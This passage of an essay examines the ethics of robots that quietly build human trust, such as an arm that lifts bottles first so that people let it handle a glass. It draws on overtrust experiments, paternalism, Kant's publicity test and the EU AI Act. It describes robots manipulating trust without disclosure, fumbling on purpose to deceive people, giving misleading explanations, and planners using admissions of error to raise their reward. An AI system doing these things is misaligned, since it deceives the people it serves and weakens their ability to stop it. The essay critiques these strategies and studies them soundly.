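Even if the designers are right about all the facts, their argument depends on the idea that a good result, reached by fair means, makes the influence legitimate. Critics of paternalism deny this. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with someone's choices without their consent because you think they will be better off. A friend who hides your cigarettes may improve your health, but you can still complain that the decision was yours to make.

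The robot interferes less than the friend does. It hides nothing the person wants, and the person can stop it at any moment. It also tries to correct a factual mistake without changing the person's values, and many opponents of paternalism allow that kind of interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thinks that if there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back without violating his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

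Mill's condition that there be no time for a warning weakens the robot's case, because the person at the table is in no danger and nobody is in a hurry. The arm can't speak, but its designers can print a card, show a number on a screen, or mention the arm's record when they hand it over. Someone who could easily have warned the man on the bridge, but instead arranged the scenery so that he would turn back by himself, would owe him an explanation.

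HRI Value Compass takes a similar view of robots that help people decide. The experts consulted for it wanted autonomy to be about improving the user's ability to make decisions, rather than about what the robot can do. A robot could meet that standard by leaving people better able to judge when to let it work. The trust-POMDP is built to get the right decision about this glass, and a person who has learned to trust the robot by watching it move bottles is no better prepared for the next robot.

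Teachers and physiotherapists also change people's confidence by choosing which tasks come first, but their pupils and patients come to them for that purpose. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table has not asked it to change their attitudes, even if they would have agreed to that.

### What an intervention protects

Stopping the arm matters more than most things a person does at the table, because it is how they catch the robot's errors, including those that arise from problems the designers didn't foresee, such as a worn gripper, a wrong number in the reward, or a child reaching across the table. The trust-building strategy succeeds by getting people to stop the arm less often, so it needs a better justification than a strategy that gets them to stack plates more neatly.

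In Chen and colleagues' tests, the arm never failed, so any drop in interventions was an improvement. With a fallible arm, some interventions save a glass and others stop a move that would have succeeded, so a drop in the total doesn't show which kind has become rarer.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how people's checks on a machine change as it keeps working. Their 110 participants imagined being on a four-week safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they chose between an enjoyable day trip, with no way to call home, and a dull drive to another village, where they could check on the cat and raise the alarm if necessary. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If a participant took the day trip on all three days, the cat died.

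As the successes added up, trust rose quickly and people checked less. This seems reasonable, since checking meant giving up a day's pleasure and three good weeks made a failure look unlikely. But if people stop checking after a run of successes, checking won't protect them when the machine changes, and a strategy that gets them to stop sooner makes the problem worse. The experiment used videos and an imaginary cat, so real owners might have checked more often.

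Designers who want both trust and a working safeguard could make it easier for people to intervene. If a robot arm pauses over the glass for a second before closing its gripper, a person who trusts it has one more chance to notice that something is wrong. The team reward would have to give some value to that chance, or nothing would lead the planner to include the pause.

### Following a robot that has just failed

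The argument that a person can always stop the robot holds only if people do so when they have good reason to. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues, reports the experiment that did most to cast doubt on this. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led each of 26 people to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, describes a robot that went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

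Soon afterwards, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

The researchers then tried robots with more serious faults. Georgia Tech puts the total at 42 volunteers. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of them followed the robot, 2 waited with it for further instructions, and 3 used the marked exit. If the 42 include the first 26, then 11 of the other 16 followed the robot. Some of them followed when it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

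These numbers show what people did, but it is less clear why they did it. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and the researchers suspect people saw it as an authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers raised. People may have guessed they weren't in danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. In the main test the robot also pointed to a real exit, so people could still get out by following it. I think the study is strong evidence that people can rely on a robot despite its bad record, and much weaker evidence about how much they trusted it.

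In later experiments, a robot's bad record seemed to matter more. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75 per cent of people followed a robot towards an exit. The figure was 60 per cent when the robot had already made a mistake, and below 12 per cent when a crowd was also running the other way. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 study, says his group has had mixed results when checking simulations against physical experiments.

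The evidence from outside emergencies is also uneven. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while helping people with bathing and feeding. Younger adults trusted the bathing robot less when the errors began, but their trust returned to its starting level while the errors continued. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people found an erratic home robot less trustworthy but went along with its odd requests as readily as before.

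By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decision-making, found that people who got ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and none described following it blindly. These findings rely on participants' written accounts of themselves, though, and Wagner has found that people's accounts of what they did in evacuations often conflict with their recorded movements.

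None of these robots used easy jobs to build trust first, yet the studies suggest that people sometimes leave a robot alone when they should stop it. They also raise a doubt about the fumbling arm, since people in a hurry might watch it drop the bottles and still let it take the glass.

### Asking first

Consent would answer much of the complaint about paternalism, because a person who has agreed to let a robot influence their trust can hardly object that it did. But Chen and colleagues' participants agreed only to take part in a study, and did not know that one of the robots had chosen the order of its actions to change their minds. An owner learns just as little by buying a robot arm or accepting its terms of service.

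Useful consent would cover the purpose as well as the task. The arm's first screen could explain that it starts with easy objects because people are then more willing to let it handle fragile ones, and offer a setting that turns this off. The timing of the request also matters, because once the robot has lifted the bottles, it has already influenced the judgement of the person it is asking.

Many people would probably agree to have a robot raise their trust, but a prediction that someone would agree is not consent, and designers could often find out by asking. Even if the owner has accepted the setting, the person standing by the table may be a visitor who has not. Consent also doesn't make the overrated arm any safer. A person can agree to have their trust raised without knowing that the robot drops two glasses in five.

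### Could the robot give its reason aloud?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a version of a well-known test for politics, arguing that a plan is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. In the table example, the robot's chosen order passes this test if the robot could announce its real reason for choosing it and still achieve what the order was for.

| Robot | What it would have to announce | Would the plan survive? |
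|---|---|---|
| Able, moves bottles first | "I can lift the glass. I'm starting with bottles so that you'll let me." | Probably, at least in part |
| Able, announces its plan | The same, and it does | Yes, if it gives the whole reason |
| Unreliable, moves bottles first | "I often drop glasses. I'm lifting bottles so that you'll let me try one." | No |
| Drops bottles on purpose | "I'm dropping these so that you'll take the glass." | The fumbling would be pointless |
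| Has different aims | "I want your trust so that I can put your glass in the dishwasher." | No, unless the person doesn't mind |

How much trust the able robot keeps after announcing its plan depends on how complete the announcement is. "You can watch me work before I touch the glass" sounds harmless. If the robot added that bottles are easy and that even a clumsy arm could lift them, some people would see its success with them as weaker evidence. The robot would then lose any extra trust that came from people overrating that evidence, but keep the trust that the evidence justified.

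The test gives a stranger result for the fumbling robot, which drops bottles so that the person will take the glass. If the robot admitted that it was dropping bottles because it was bad with glasses, the person would still take the glass, and the admission alone would be enough. The fumbling is therefore unnecessary wherever the robot has some way to communicate, which is a better objection to it than that it involves a trick.

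However, passing the test is only weak evidence that an influence is legitimate. A plan that could be made public may still be secret, as the silent robot's is. Some influences, such as guilt trips, also work well in the open without giving anyone a good reason to comply.

### Whether telling people spoils the effect

Research on nudges suggests that disclosing them often weakens their effect only a little. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had some options selected in advance. The researchers told people about these defaults either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The defaults still affected people's choices.

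This is encouraging for a robot that announces its strategy, but a default on a form works partly through inertia, since a person can know about it and not care enough to change it. Starting with the bottles works by changing what someone believes about the gripper, so learning why the bottles came first gives that person a new reason to discount them.

Explanations of a robot's decisions are a closer comparison. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had a robot generate explanations automatically, and Chen and colleagues cite their work as showing that this improved trust and performance in teams. The performance result is more useful, because higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. A good explanation should lower people's trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

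Explanations can also work for the wrong reason. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a simulated office with a robot that had already led them on a pointless detour. When the emergency began, the robot offered to lead them one way while a crowd ran the other. Each group of about 60 people got a different message:

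| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| The invitation, because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The fact that something is a robot is not a reason to follow it. The rise from 12 to 25 per cent was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but the last message had a clear effect, nearly quadrupling the share of people who followed a robot with a poor record. That message was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away, and people could not check this. A longer explanation worked no better than a short one and added about seven seconds to the escape.

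General warnings seem to offer little protection. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. They then had to identify one image as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. After their first answer, a robot gave its opinion, having already told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

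In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with people, they changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54. They were more likely to change their answer when they had been unsure of it. The task was hard and people were never told whether they had been right, so they could not learn that the robot was useless. Someone working at a table with a robot arm, by contrast, does see whether it drops things. Still, "I may be wrong" is a much less useful warning than "I am right half the time", which would have given people reason to ignore the robot.

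In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people had to choose between a healthcare robot's account and a family member's memory. They tended to side with the robot, many of them even when they suspected it had malfunctioned or someone had interfered with it. They tended to do this whether the robot communicated a lot or a little about itself.

Admitting mistakes may even raise trust in a robot. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84 per cent of participants reported more trust when the robot admitted its errors. This is good news for honest designers who fear that admissions would drive people away. But a trust-aware planner could also learn to use admissions as it uses bottles, whenever they increase its reward.

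The timing of disclosure also matters. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had a robot make a mistake in a simulated evacuation with 319 participants. An apology, a promise to do better or a further reason to trust the robot could each repair trust if the robot offered it when asking people to follow again, but not straight after the mistake. This suggests that the arm should give people information as it reaches for the glass, when they are about to use that information.

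Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that too much transparency can overwhelm people, and that language models' explanations can be convincing but wrong. They want robots to give people enough information to understand what the robot is doing, in a form that suits the person. For example, a full explanation of the trust-POMDP would help few people who are clearing a table with the robot.

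### Other ways to the same result

The case for silent trust-building weakens further if something more open would work nearly as well. Designers have at least three options.

The simplest disclosure is to state the arm's success rate for each object. Suppose a person would give the arm a 60 per cent chance with the glass, and a label on it says that it lifts 19 out of 20. Letting the arm try is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least three quarters. The person only has to think the label is about 43 per cent likely to be accurate, because 0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.6 is just over 0.75. An honest label is also useful when the arm is bad, because people who read "Lifts 12 glasses out of 20" know to step in without the arm having to drop a bottle.

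A buyer or a consumer group can test the rate printed on a label, and the company can be held to it. The rate can still be wrong, because designers may overrate the arm or a laboratory result may not hold in a dim kitchen. But if the company relies on the order of the bottles instead, it has made no claim that anyone can test or hold it to.

The robot could also let the person choose the order. They can then test whatever they doubt, and they know that the robot didn't pick its own examples. But some people will choose badly. In the rough example, starting with the glass earned about 3 points less than starting with the bottles, so a nervous person who chose the glass first and then stopped the arm could lose that much. The robot could reduce this risk by recommending the bottles first and explaining why, while leaving the decision to the person.

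The robot could also demonstrate something close to the hard task by lifting the unbreakable goblet, which is much better evidence than lifting bottles. But Ullrich and colleagues found that a demonstration of the feeding robot's skill had little or only temporary effect compared with people's own experience of it. Lifting a goblet that is already on the person's own table, as part of the job, might count as both demonstration and experience.

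I would combine the label with the goblet and keep the bottles-first order, which also means that early mistakes do less damage. Chen and colleagues did not test any of these alternatives, so silence may work better. If it does, one likely source of the extra points is that people overestimate what success with the bottles proves.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

European law sets a much lower standard. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. A system breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

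- It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

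The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on things like its severity, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the affected people are. Ordinary persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy falls outside the ban. The ban applies even if a company can show that it never intended the harm.

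The able robot probably falls outside the rule. It does lead some people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and a regulator could argue about whether silently choosing the order is a manipulative technique. But the bottles are in plain view, and seeing them probably doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. Above all, no harm results, because the robot clears the table without breaking the glass.

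The harm condition also permits versions of the robot that are much harder to defend. The fumbling arm deceives people to prevent damage. The unreliable arm may break a wine glass, but one glass is unlikely to count as significant harm. The same strategy could cause significant harm if a robot won a patient's trust by handling pillows and then dropped the patient while lifting them out of bed.

Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards such as explicit consent. A robot that pretended to lose interest so that a stroke patient would do more of the exercise might therefore be legal if the patient had agreed to it beforehand, even if the patient didn't know which of the robot's lapses were real.
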